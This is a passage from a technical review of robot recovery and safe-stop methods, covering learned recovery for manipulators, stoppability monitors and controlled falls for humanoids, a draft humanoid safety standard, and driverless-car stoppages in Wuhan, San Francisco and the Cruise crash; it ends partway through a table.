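A prediction from Backtrack's head that the policy will fail does not mean that retreating would turn out better. *ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the failure detector and compares the alternatives directly. Before each new batch of actions, the system considers three options: carry on with the policy's plan, move the camera and query the policy again from the new view, or plan a fresh grasp at the object's current position. A learned model predicts the scene 64 control steps ahead under each option, and a second network scores the task progress in each prediction. The robot takes the option with the highest score, or carries on with the policy's plan if there is a tie.

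The experimenters tested this with π0.5 on five simulated tasks. They either hid the target object behind a thin pillar or shifted it by 4 cm during the task.

| Method | No disturbance | Object shifted | Object hidden | Both disturbances together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry on | 53.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Fixed schedule of camera moves | 36.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Fixed schedule of new grasps | 70.0% | 33.3% | 10.0% | 21.7% |
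| ForkCast | 76.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Best option in hindsight | 83.3% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The second row also shows spoiled successes. Moving the camera helped when something hid the object but hurt performance when nothing did. ForkCast avoided most of that harm by choosing case by case. The individual figures are rough because each condition had only 30 episodes, but ForkCast also beat the unaided policy in all four settings of a test on a real two-armed robot.

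The last row comes from a version that tried every option in the simulator first and then kept the one with the most progress. ForkCast came within two points of it under disturbance, so choosing better would add little, and the robot is now limited by its short list of repairs. Choosing is also slow, because prediction and scoring take about 1.4 seconds and the robot has to move its camera to gather candidate views before every decision, even when it then carries on as planned. That delay is tolerable for an arm above a table but too slow for a biped that is already falling. ForkCast also has no option to halt, so when the robot should stop, it still picks the best of three bad continuations.

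### Learning new recoveries without losing old ones

Engineers can also teach a controller to recover from particular disturbances, one at a time, but each new skill may interfere with something the controller already did well. In *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) measured what is lost by ruling out such interference, using simulated humanoids that follow recorded movements while being pushed.

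Each skill consists of a correction, which the system adds to the base controller's commands for about 0.4 seconds, and an entry rule that determines when to apply it. The experimenters fit the rule so that it rejects every state in a stored collection of successful runs. They admit the skill only if the combined controller reproduces the new recovery by itself and replays every stored run exactly. Exact replay is possible because the simulator is deterministic, so a run in which the new rule never fires is identical to the run without it.

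On 192 pushes not used in training, two rounds of learning per movement raised the number of recoveries from 60 to 122, and the controller kept all its original successes. The experimenters then refitted the entry rules without the protection. Recoveries rose to 144, with the controller recovering from 33 more pushes but failing on 11 it had previously survived. It also failed on eight stored runs that it used to complete.

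Protection therefore resulted in a net 22 fewer recoveries out of 192. The experimenters tried to reduce this loss by protecting only the stored runs that would otherwise have changed, but regained none of the lost recoveries. The runs that needed protection were the same ones in which the new skill would have intervened.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends mostly on how disruptive a change in behaviour would be elsewhere. If a company has to repeat months of tests whenever a controller's behaviour changes, an exact list of unchanged behaviour may be worth more than 22 recoveries. However, the guarantee covers only the stored runs. A real humanoid never starts twice from exactly the same state, so the proof as it stands does not apply to hardware.

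### Task success is not safety

The main objection to recovery is that most of this evidence measures task completion rather than safety. The results for CoachSI, Backtrack, ForkCast and VLA-Corrector are counts of completed tasks. An arm that knocks over a glass while moving a cup can still be counted as successful if the cup ends up in the right place. ForkCast's progress score is based on the distance between the object and its goal, so hitting someone's hand along the way would not in itself lower the score.

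A retry can also repeat the act that caused the trouble. If a pan's handle has caught on the edge of the stove, a policy that pulls, backs off and pulls again has three or four chances to tip the pan over, while a robot that halts after the first pull has one. If each attempt carried an independent 1% risk of harm, the original attempt and three retries would together carry a risk of nearly 4%. The real risk is probably higher, because retries happen mostly in situations that have already gone wrong.

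Backing off also carries risks. A person may have reached into the space behind the arm since it was last clear. An arm that returns only approximately to its earlier position may open its gripper a few centimetres above the counter. Moving after an accident can also make it worse, as when a Cruise driverless car tried to pull over with a pedestrian trapped beneath it.

No retry happens if the monitor misses the problem. Santhanam and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures in the door-handle experiment to missed detections that ended with the arm hitting the handle. Backtrack also neither halts nor calls for help after its third retreat, so a policy that has failed repeatedly keeps control for the rest of the episode. An engineer could easily fix that by making a halt the last resort.

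Earlier research did count harm. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained two policies by trial and error, one to do the task and one to get out of danger. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the risk of taking action *a* in state *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[Σ *γ*ᵗ*c*ₜ],

where *c*ₜ is 1 if the robot violates a constraint *t* steps from now and 0 otherwise, E is the expected value, and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An episode ends at its first violation. If the task policy proposes an action whose *Q* is above a chosen limit, the recovery policy acts instead, and the task policy resumes once its proposals are acceptable again.

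With *γ* = 1, *Q* is the probability of ever violating a constraint. A smaller *γ* gives less weight to distant violations. At *γ* = 0.9, a certain collision 20 steps away gives a *Q* of 0.12. If the limit on *Q* is 0.3, the recovery policy would not take over until the collision was 11 steps away, which may be too late for a heavy or fast machine.

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method on both violations and completed tasks. By their measure, Recovery RL balanced the two 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation, and three times better on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles. Violations still occurred because the safe region is only a network's estimate. The critic also has to learn from examples of the harm it should prevent. Engineers can collect such examples by letting a robot topple blocks, but not by letting it injure people.

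### Recovery inside a verified set

Supporters of recovery can reply that a retry need not be safe in itself if it happens inside a verified region. Berrueta and colleagues certify such a region, a tube around a trusted controller's path. Inside the tube, the learned policy can retreat, retry or make mistakes, and it can try again once the trusted controller has brought the machine back.

Berrueta and colleagues tested this with a simulated quadrotor whose fast flight plan assumed that obstacles were smaller than they were. The drone crashed in all 20 trials with a standard safety filter that relied on the same wrong assumption, but all 20 flights with the certified tube were safe. In seven of those flights, the drone reached the edge of the tube earlier than planned, and switching controllers there still kept it safe. The tube method also reached the goal in 22.5% less time on average than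 another safe method, which blends the two controllers' commands instead of switching. The team also ran the tube method on a full-size racing car in the rain, where it repeatedly brought the car back from an aggressive line at the limit of its grip.

The handover has to come early enough, and the time available can be very short. *RAYA* (Mahajan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drone in strong wind whose learned warning signal came on at 0.75 seconds. By 0.85 seconds, a safety filter that could only correct the controller's finished commands had no workable correction left, although the drone did not fail until 5.45 seconds. The RAYA method uses the warning while choosing the command. As the safety margin shrinks, it gives less weight to staying on course and more to staying level, while the drone continues its mission.

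Across 4,200 simulated flights in deliberately severe conditions, the survival rate was 34.2% with an ordinary controller, 34.5% when the learned warning was added as a filter on finished commands, and 40.8% with RAYA. On a real 35 g drone, flying in wind with either altered aerodynamics or weakened motors, RAYA completed all ten of its missions, while three other controllers failed every time. The learned warning signal comes with no proof, but it can only add to the controller's fixed limits on motion and thrust, so a bad estimate cannot permit a command that those limits forbid.

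Other designs give weaker guarantees but can be used more widely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) lets a learned policy act only where a backup can, with high probability, return the system within a set number of steps to a region already proved safe. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallbacks in parallel and, from those whose predicted paths are safe, selects the one that leaves the robot the widest choice of commands. It simulates only a limited time ahead, so it does not prove that the robot stays safe after that.

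As with verified backups, this works best for drones and cars. The quadrotor's tube kept it within 8 cm of the trusted path, and the certificate depended on knowing the maximum obstacle size. That kind of certificate would not work for a robot hand in a cluttered drawer, because the hand has to touch things and the harm depends on what it touches. An engineer can still cap the arm's speed and force during a retry and keep it out of the space where people stand. Those limits are easy to verify and would prevent many injuries, but an arm moving slowly and gently can still pour hot coffee over someone's hand.

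## Can the machine reach a safe stop? Evidence from walking robots

A speed limit makes a robot arm's retry fairly safe because the arm can stop at almost any point. A walking robot often has to take another step before it can stop, and if that step goes wrong, the robot falls. Whether a biped stops successfully depends on its posture and speed when it receives the order.

### Why bipeds are hard to stop

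A biped collapses without power to correct its balance. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), an IEEE study group's report, gives the average humanoid's height as 163 cm and its weight as 66 kg. A humanoid of that weight releases about 520 J if its centre of mass drops 80 cm, more than three times as much as the 10 kg casting would if a robot arm dropped it.

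Leaving the power on is not enough if the robot is moving. A walking robot whose centre of mass stays at a roughly constant height *h* behaves much like an upside-down pendulum. Engineers use this model to calculate the capture point, the spot on the ground where the robot has to put its weight in order to come to rest:

*ξ* = *x* + *v*√(*h*/*g*).

Here *x* is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, *v* is its speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the capture point is under the robot's feet, the robot can stop without stepping. Otherwise it has to step at least as far as the capture point.

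With *h* = 0.9 m, the square root is about 0.3 seconds. At 0.3 m/s, the capture point is 9 cm ahead of the centre of mass, which is probably still under the front foot. At 1 m/s it is 30 cm ahead, and the robot has to take a step. At 3 m/s it is 91 cm ahead, and most humanoids would need several steps.

Any delay makes the step longer. Even if the robot pushes on the ground with its toes, the distance from them to the capture point doubles about every 0.21 seconds, so a capture point 10 cm beyond the toes when an operator presses the button will be 20 cm beyond them a fifth of a second later. The swinging foot also needs time to land, so a robot may be able to stop at one moment in its stride but not at the next, even at the same speed. In *Emergent stop for humanoid robots*, Tanaka, Takubo and colleagues (2006) dealt with this by shifting the planned pressure point under the robot's feet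 by an amount that depended on when the stop command arrived.

Stopping when a signal is lost, as factory machines do, can make a biped fall. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the safety controller for the company's humanoid, Digit, used to be outside the robot, and Digit fell over if communication failed. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. This kind of stop ends with the power off, so a biped also needs a final posture that it can hold without its motors, such as sitting or kneeling.

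Existing safety rules fit walking robots badly. Prather and Keller point out that under most safety standards, a stop must not introduce new hazards. But a humanoid may have to step, recoil or swing its arms to reach a stable stance, and any of these movements could hit someone. A literal reading of the rule would forbid the movements that prevent a fall.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

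Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, turn the problem into one that a network can learn. They fix a stopping controller and define the stoppability of a state *x* as

*V*(*x*) = Pr(the robot reaches the final stance in time, without leaving *S* on the way | the stop begins in *x*).

The safe set, *S*, contains the states in which the robot is balanced, touches nothing it should not and keeps its joints within their limits. A state is stoppable if *V*(*x*) is at least a chosen threshold *α*. A better stopping controller would make more states stoppable.

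The stop ends with the robot standing on both feet and its arms raised beside its body. The robot needs power to keep standing, so this is in effect a category 2 stop. It gives no protection if the battery or the balance controller fails.

They tested the idea on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, which took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another spot and put it down. Repeated failed stops could wreck a real robot, so they ran the stops in simulation. They recorded the robot doing its task, set the simulator to a state from the recording, started the stop there and noted whether it succeeded. A network trained on enough of these pass-or-fail labels learns to output the probability that a stop will succeed. For example, if 80 of 100 stops from similar states succeed, the output that minimises its training error is 0.8.

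Many states in a recording are easy to classify, and training on them improves the network little. The team's method, PRISM, therefore concentrates on the boundary between stoppable and unstoppable states. It starts with three recordings and adds three more in each round. After each round, it finds the kinds of state where the network's errors are largest and samples them more densely from the new recordings.

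| Test | Sampling | Recordings | Labelled states | Accuracy on unstoppable states | Accuracy on stoppable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation | Even | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulation | Even | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Real robot's recordings | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Real robot's recordings | Even | 20 | 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |
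| Real robot's recordings | Even | 33 | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

PRISM did much better in simulation than even sampling with a similar number of labels, but it also used nearly twice as many recordings. When both used 54 recordings, even sampling was slightly more accurate but needed 71% more labels. There is no comparison with sparser even sampling of all 54 recordings, which would show how much of PRISM's gain comes from concentrating on the boundary and how much from seeing more varied behaviour.

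The figures for the real robot come from five recordings of it performing the task, which the network had not seen, but the stops again took place in the simulator. The experimenters also checked for collisions in simulation, using an augmented-reality headset to line up the virtual surroundings with the real robot. The 94.1% therefore measures how well the network predicts the simulator's results from a real robot's states, not how often the real robot would have stopped safely.

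The 70.0% means that 30% of the stoppable states set off a false alarm. About 35% of the states in the training recordings were unstoppable. If the same share applies in use, the monitor would correctly flag about 329 of every 1,000 states and wrongly flag another 195. Because that is more than half of all states, a robot that stopped at every warning would get very little done.

### Most failed stops were collisions

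When the experimenters sampled the simulated task evenly for the training data, about 28% of the states were unstoppable. An operator who pressed the stop button at a random moment would therefore have caused a collision or a fall more than a quarter of the time. The paper describes such failures as rare in normal operation, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

Most of the risk came from picking up the object and putting it down. Walking between the two places was much safer, even though walking is what makes a biped difficult to stop. This is because the stopping controller raises the robot's arms without accounting for its surroundings. In a typical failure, the legs stayed still and the upper body hit something as it moved to the final posture.

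A different stop would probably avoid many of these collisions. A robot that is already standing with its hand in a cart could hold its arms still, or pull the hand out the way it went in before raising it. The labels also count a hand brushing the cart as a failure, just like a fall, so they do not measure harm.

Sun and colleagues tested a trained monitor on simulated robots with different joint damping, motor settings and ground friction. Most of these changes barely affected the monitor, but high friction reduced its accuracy on unstoppable states from 88.8% to 74.7%. They explain that a robot's feet normally slip a little as it brakes, but on a floor with too much grip they can't, so the robot's momentum tips it over the edge of its feet.

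High friction also raised the number of unstoppable states by about 510, from roughly 2,570 to 3,080 in test sets of about 8,400 states. The number the monitor missed rose by about 490, from roughly 290 to 780. If the monitor still recognised the original unstoppable states as well as before, it missed nearly all the additional ones. It had been trained mostly on arm collisions and had apparently learned little about falls.

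### When a warning comes too late

Sun and colleagues also want the monitor to start a stop automatically whenever its estimate of *V* drops below *α*. But a stop started below that threshold is unlikely to be reliable enough. Suppose *V* drops from 0.95 to 0.05 as the robot's hand enters the cart. The monitor would then start the stop just when raising the arm would drive it into the side of the cart. It might have been safer to let the robot finish picking up the object.

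A high threshold helps if stoppability declines gradually. With *α* = 0.9, the stop begins while it still has nearly a 90% chance of success. Stoppability might decline this way during a slow loss of balance, but Sun and colleagues describe the outcomes of their stops as nearly deterministic, so *V* may jump from almost 1 to almost 0. The monitor could instead check the state that the next command would produce, as in the Simplex architecture, and block any command that leaves the stoppable set. With this stop, however, that rule might prevent the robot from ever picking anything up.

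The threshold is also confusing to set because the paper's results appear to use the opposite convention from its trigger rule. Under the rule, raising *α* makes the monitor more cautious, so it should catch more unstoppable states. In the threshold experiment, however, raising *α* from 0.47 to 0.57 reduced accuracy on unstoppable states from 99.4% to 81.5% and increased accuracy on stoppable ones from 62.1% to 98.9%. The most likely explanation is that the experiment applied *α* to the predicted probability of failure, since the paper's chart of the monitor's output also uses positive scores for unsafe states. An engineer who followed the written rule and raised *α* for safety could make the monitor miss more failures.

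The same results show that at least 37% of the stoppable states had scores between 0.47 and 0.57. This is odd if the outcomes are nearly deterministic, because a well-calibrated monitor would give most of those states a score close to 0 or 1. Engineers should therefore choose the threshold by testing it, rather than assume that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of stopping safely. The paper also uses the 0.47 threshold to claim that the monitor meets an industrial integrity level. The section *How a safe-state design is assessed* examines that claim.

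Another option, which Sun and colleagues suggest for future work, is to steer the robot back into the stoppable set before stopping it. A robot with its hand in a cart would first withdraw the hand, and one walking too fast would slow down over several steps. This takes time, so it works better for a robot that is balanced but badly placed than for one already toppling.

*Agile But Safe* (2024) had already used a related method on a four-legged robot running among obstacles. A network estimated a reach-avoid value, which indicates whether a controller can reach its goal without failing on the way. If the value showed that the robot would collide under its fast-running controller, a recovery controller took over, and the same network helped choose the robot's speed and direction during recovery.

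That value describes what will happen if the robot carries on, while PRISM's describes what will happen if it stops. A robot would ideally have both estimates. A stop with a 60% chance of success is sensible if carrying on would almost certainly cause a crash, but not if the robot only needs another second to put down a box.

### Choosing to fall

Sometimes the robot can neither stop nor return to a state from which it could. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) presents Safe-Stop, which pairs a learned stopping controller with two estimators and attempts a stop only if both indicate that it is feasible. Otherwise the robot goes into a damped fall, in which its joints resist movement but do not hold a posture.

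One estimator learns from the results of actual attempts, much as PRISM does. The other uses a Hamilton–Jacobi backup, a rule that works backwards from later states to earlier ones. A common form is

*V*(*x*) = max{*g*(*x*), min{*ℓ*(*x*), *V*(*x*′)}},

where *x*′ is the next state. The function *g* is positive if the robot has failed and negative otherwise, and *ℓ* is zero or negative once it has reached a stable stance. In this convention, *V* is a margin instead of a probability, and the stop works if *V* is zero or less.

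Suppose a stop takes the robot through three states, with *ℓ* = 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, and *g* = −0.3, −0.05 and −0.2. The robot reaches its stance in the third state, so *V* is −0.1 there. Working backwards gives −0.05 for both earlier states. The stop succeeds, but *V* also shows how close the robot came to failing, which a pass-or-fail label does not. If *g* had been +0.1 in the second state, *V* would have been +0.1 in both earlier states, and the robot should not have attempted the stop.

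Requiring both estimators to approve a stop reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong rejections. Suppose each estimator wrongly approves 10% of the states from which the robot can't stop safely and wrongly rejects 5% of those from which it can. If the errors are independent, requiring both to approve reduces wrong approvals to 1% but raises wrong rejections to almost 10%. Each wrong rejection makes a robot fall when it could have stopped. Requiring agreement also prevents fewer wrong approvals if both estimators make the same mistakes, for example because they learned from the same inaccurate simulator.

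Safe-Stop's estimators and stopping controller do not depend on what the robot was doing before the stop, so engineers can use them for different tasks without retraining. This is an advantage over PRISM, whose monitor covers one task in one place. But a damped fall makes sense only if the robot is going to fall anyway. It would be a poor response in most of PRISM's unstoppable states, where the robot was standing still and the worst likely outcome was a knock against a cart.

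### Falling with less damage

A robot can also learn to fall better. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to recognise an unavoidable fall and another to control the robot on the way down. They generated 81,920 simulated recordings of a G1 that was pushed, tripped or given faulty sensor readings as it walked. To train the first network, they labelled the first two-thirds of each recording as safe and the last fraction of a second before impact as falling. They ignored the part in between because nobody could say exactly when the fall had become inevitable.

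When the last 0.2 seconds were labelled as falling, the predictor gave an average warning of 0.41 seconds. The second network then took over. Its training penalised impacts on the head and hands far more than impacts on the torso, thighs or elbows. In the falls it learned, the robot often pulled in its legs to lower its pelvis and sometimes turned its waist 180 degrees, which a person could not do.

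Meng and colleagues compared this with three simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls:

| Response | Peak joint torque | Peak contact force | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking controller | 613 N·m | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Hold an upright standing posture | 402 N·m | 3,132 N | 82% |
| Damp the joints | 304 N·m | 3,138 N | 56% |
| SafeFall | 132 N·m | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

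SafeFall's headline result is a 68.3% reduction in peak contact force compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping, the reduction was 59%. On the real robot, the experimenters measured peak impulse instead, which was 22.1% lower than with damping. This supports the simulation, where the reduction in impulse was 18%, but the improvement is much smaller by this measure than by peak force. The method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, although stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage. *VIGOR* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds vision and treats avoiding a fall, softening it and standing up again as a single problem.

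Each false alarm makes a stable robot fall. In simulation, the predictor wrongly flagged 0.06% of stable states. It runs 50 times a second on the real robot, so if the errors were spread evenly, the robot would fall needlessly about once every 33 seconds. Ordinary walking should produce far fewer false alarms, because they tend to cluster around disturbances and the test recordings were full of deliberate ones. The real robot had none when the experimenters pushed it gently. Even so, a robot that walks all day would need a much lower rate than the one in simulation. The experimenters also had to retrain the predictor for a different walking style, although the falling controller still worked.

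These results make it possible to estimate when a robot should give up on stopping. Suppose a successful stop does no harm, a failed attempt does harm *F* and a deliberate fall does harm *D*. If the stop has a probability *p* of succeeding, attempting it is better on average when (1 − *p*)*F* < *D*, or

*p* > 1 − *D*/*F*.

Suppose we measure harm crudely by the peak contact forces in the table, and assume that a failed stop is as bad as falling with the walking controller still running. The robot should then attempt the stop whenever *p* exceeds 22% if the alternative is a damped fall, or 68% if the alternative is SafeFall. A robot that can fall with less harm should therefore give up on doubtful stops sooner. Safe-Stop's strict agreement rule also seems to make more sense with a better fall than the damped one it uses.

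However, the force on the robot doesn't reliably indicate the danger to people. SafeFall's training rewarded the robot for protecting its own parts but included no term for people nearby. An arm that reaches out to soften the landing could hit someone. Prather and Keller suggest that when someone approaches, a humanoid should keep both feet on the ground and adopt a stance from which it would fall away from that person if it lost power. They also describe a possible safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for its speed. For the average humanoid, that radius is more than 1.5 metres even when the robot is standing still.

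A simpler safeguard is to separate people from the robot with a physical barrier. Agility says it has done this for every Digit it has deployed, wherever the robot's movement or stability poses a risk to employees. It intends its fifth-generation robot to work without barriers, sharing a space with people at a safe distance. With a barrier, a failed stop damages equipment instead of injuring someone, though the barrier does not help the robot stop.

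### A standard still in draft

Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) reports that Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told a trade show that the humanoid industry lacked even a basic emergency stop button. Companies including Agility and Boston Dynamics are now helping to write ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that balance by active control. Novanta, a supplier involved in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, which would put publication around mid-2028.

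The draft has reached committee consultation and still needs a wider vote and final approval. ISO's public summary defines these robots as ones that could become unstable without power, but it doesn't specify how they should stop, how likely a stop must be to succeed, or whether a controlled fall can count as a safe response. Novanta says the group wants to specify safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, which would leave room for learned stopping controllers.

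Specifying an outcome is useful only if someone can test for it. When Prather and Keller wrote in September 2025, no standard tests existed for a robot's ability to keep or regain its balance as a safety function. They propose several, including one in which testers unbalance the robot and record how often it recovers, how hard it hits the ground and what posture it ends in. To test stopping, testers would also need to give the stop command at different points in the stride, because a robot that stops reliably with both feet down may still fall if stopped mid-step.

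The first part of the standard will cover the robot itself, and a later part will cover its integration into a workplace. Both concern industrial use, and Part 1 excludes robots in homes, where a falling humanoid is more likely to land on a child or a pet.

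## Is a stopped machine safe where it stands? Evidence from driverless cars

Unlike a walking robot, a car doesn't risk falling over when it stops. If its brakes work, it can come to rest from almost any state within a few seconds. The danger comes afterwards, because the car may have stopped where other people are driving towards it.

The danger a stopped car poses depends mostly on the speed of approaching traffic. Suppose an approaching driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The driver needs 27 m to stop from 40 km/h and about 74 m from 80 km/h. If a lorry hides the stopped car until it is 50 m away, the slower driver stops about 23 m short of it, while the faster one hits it at about 62 km/h.

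A stop that is safe at first may also become unsafe. Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that traffic around a stopped car can change, even if the car is on the hard shoulder, so someone should end the stop as soon as possible. They found that most published work on the minimal risk condition doesn't cover what happens after the car stops.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan. TechNode (2026) describes cars standing in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

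In their statement, police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure, reported no injuries and said the cause was still under investigation. The usual figure of at least 100 stopped cars comes from a traffic officer in a video, not from that statement (Reuters, 2026). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city (Caixin Global, 2026), so about one in ten stopped. The share of cars on the road that evening that stopped was presumably higher.

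Press accounts go further than the police statement. Caixin Global mentions minor collisions, and Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, refers to online videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. These reports are consistent with the police statement, since a rear-end crash need not injure anyone, but if they are right, the lack of injuries was partly luck.

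数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary, gives the fullest explanation of the stoppage but cites no source for it. According to the article, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped each car on the spot. EVMagz reports that Apollo Go's customer service staff blamed network abnormalities. That is consistent with the article's account, but customer service staff are a weak source on an engineering failure.

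On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish its findings. 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reported on 5 September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed. By then the cars were back in service. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that China had lifted its suspension of robotaxi permits in July, and 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported on 3 August that passengers could again call a car in three districts of Wuhan.

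If the lost-contact account is correct, the learned driving software may have been working normally. In that case, the failures were in the communications and in a rule that made cars stop where they were when they lost the connection. That rule follows the factory principle of stopping when a signal is lost, which works well inside a fenced area, where no traffic approaches the machine from behind at 80 km/h.

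Poor operations then prolonged the stops. One passenger told reporters that the car turned a corner and stopped, and that a message on the screen said help would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes, nobody had come. The passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, opened the door and walked away. 凤凰网 reports that the system repeatedly cut off another passenger's emergency calls, and that customer service answered only after more than 20 attempts by phone. According to 数智研究社, one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police arrived.

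Those two hours matter because the case for halting depends on the assumption that the only loss from waiting is production and that someone will come to deal with the cause. A passenger on an elevated road can't safely stay in the car or easily walk away from it.

### Waymo at the dark traffic lights

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo robotaxis stopping at traffic lights that had gone dark. Some stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other cars to swerve around them.

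Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the long stops to a backlog of requests for human confirmation. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Occasionally, though, a car sends a request for a person to confirm that its choice is the safest. The outage produced so many of these requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer. This explanation differs from the inertia problem, in which a learned driver stays still because it is already still, although the stops looked the same from outside.

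A queue like this can fail quite suddenly. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 40 a minute. They can keep up with 36 requests a minute, but at 60 the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait seven and a half minutes. The queue eventually levels off because waiting cars send no new requests, but by then they are also blocking the junction.

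By Waymo's account, the driving software could handle the situation and the main weakness was operational. Asking for help was sensible for one car at one junction. The company had set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy is to give the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. Waymo gives no figure for how often those checks had prevented a mistake, so it is difficult to judge how much the change reduces safety.

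Waymo handled a second halt better later that day. City officials had asked residents to keep off the streets, so the company suspended the service, instructed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. This is a reasonable model for a planned halt, but it required contact with the cars, which Apollo Go may not have had in Wuhan.

In July 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge while idling. A halted electric car still has to power its computers and sensors, and perhaps its air conditioning. If these draw 2.5 kW and the battery has 10 kWh left, the car can wait for four hours. After that it can't drive away even if the problem that stopped it is gone, and somebody has to tow it.

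### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

The cars in Wuhan would probably have been safer if they had kept going for a while, but in the Cruise crash in San Francisco, staying stopped would have been safer. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs that crash from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane.

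| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath | 0 |
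| 1.83 | It sets off towards the kerb, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the software into a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet farther on | 0 |

The robotaxi stopped for a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over to reach its minimal risk condition. Its collision detector had classified the collision as a side impact, after which moving out of traffic would have made sense. Pulling over had little benefit in any case. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car also had a location error and did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

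Learned software played a larger part here than in the other two cases. As the pedestrian crossed in front of the robotaxi, before the Nissan hit her, the car kept accelerating because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be clear in time. The system later predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. After the impact, her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera, but the software detected her legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so a list of faults would miss this kind of degenerate region.

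Moving at once was a separate mistake, and a simpler one to correct. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have needed their approval before moving again. If it had stayed still for ten seconds, one of them might have had time to intervene.

A good rule might be for the car to hold still after any contact until a person has looked, and to clear the lane after most other failures. Most robotaxi collisions don't trap anybody, and a car that stays put after every scraped door will block a lane and may cause a second crash. But on a street with a 25 mph limit, a short wait with the hazard lights on adds little risk, whereas driving over somebody can kill them. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and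 would not have driven on without investigating. The car also needs an onboard version of this rule, in case the collision has cut the connection to the person who is supposed to look.

Staying stopped would have been better than moving, but it would not have made the pedestrian safe. The first stop left her under the car, and when the car finally stopped again, a tyre was resting on at least one of her legs. Like a worker pinned under a factory arm, she needed someone to free her. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists the dragging in a table of stopping incidents, although the additional harm came from the car moving again after it had stopped.

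The car stopped dragging her because it detected that it was not moving as commanded. Her body was resisting the motion and the left front wheel spun, which triggered a degraded mode that brought the car to rest. Without that mode, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A crude check on wheel slip stopped the car after the perception software had failed to, although the check never identified a person.

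### In the lane, on the shoulder or off the road

Kröger and Brettin distinguish stopping in a traffic lane from stopping on the shoulder, and also discuss driving on to an exit or a parking area. These places differ in how risky it is to stop there and in how much of the car must still work to reach them.

| Where the car stops | Fast road | City or rural road | What the car still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
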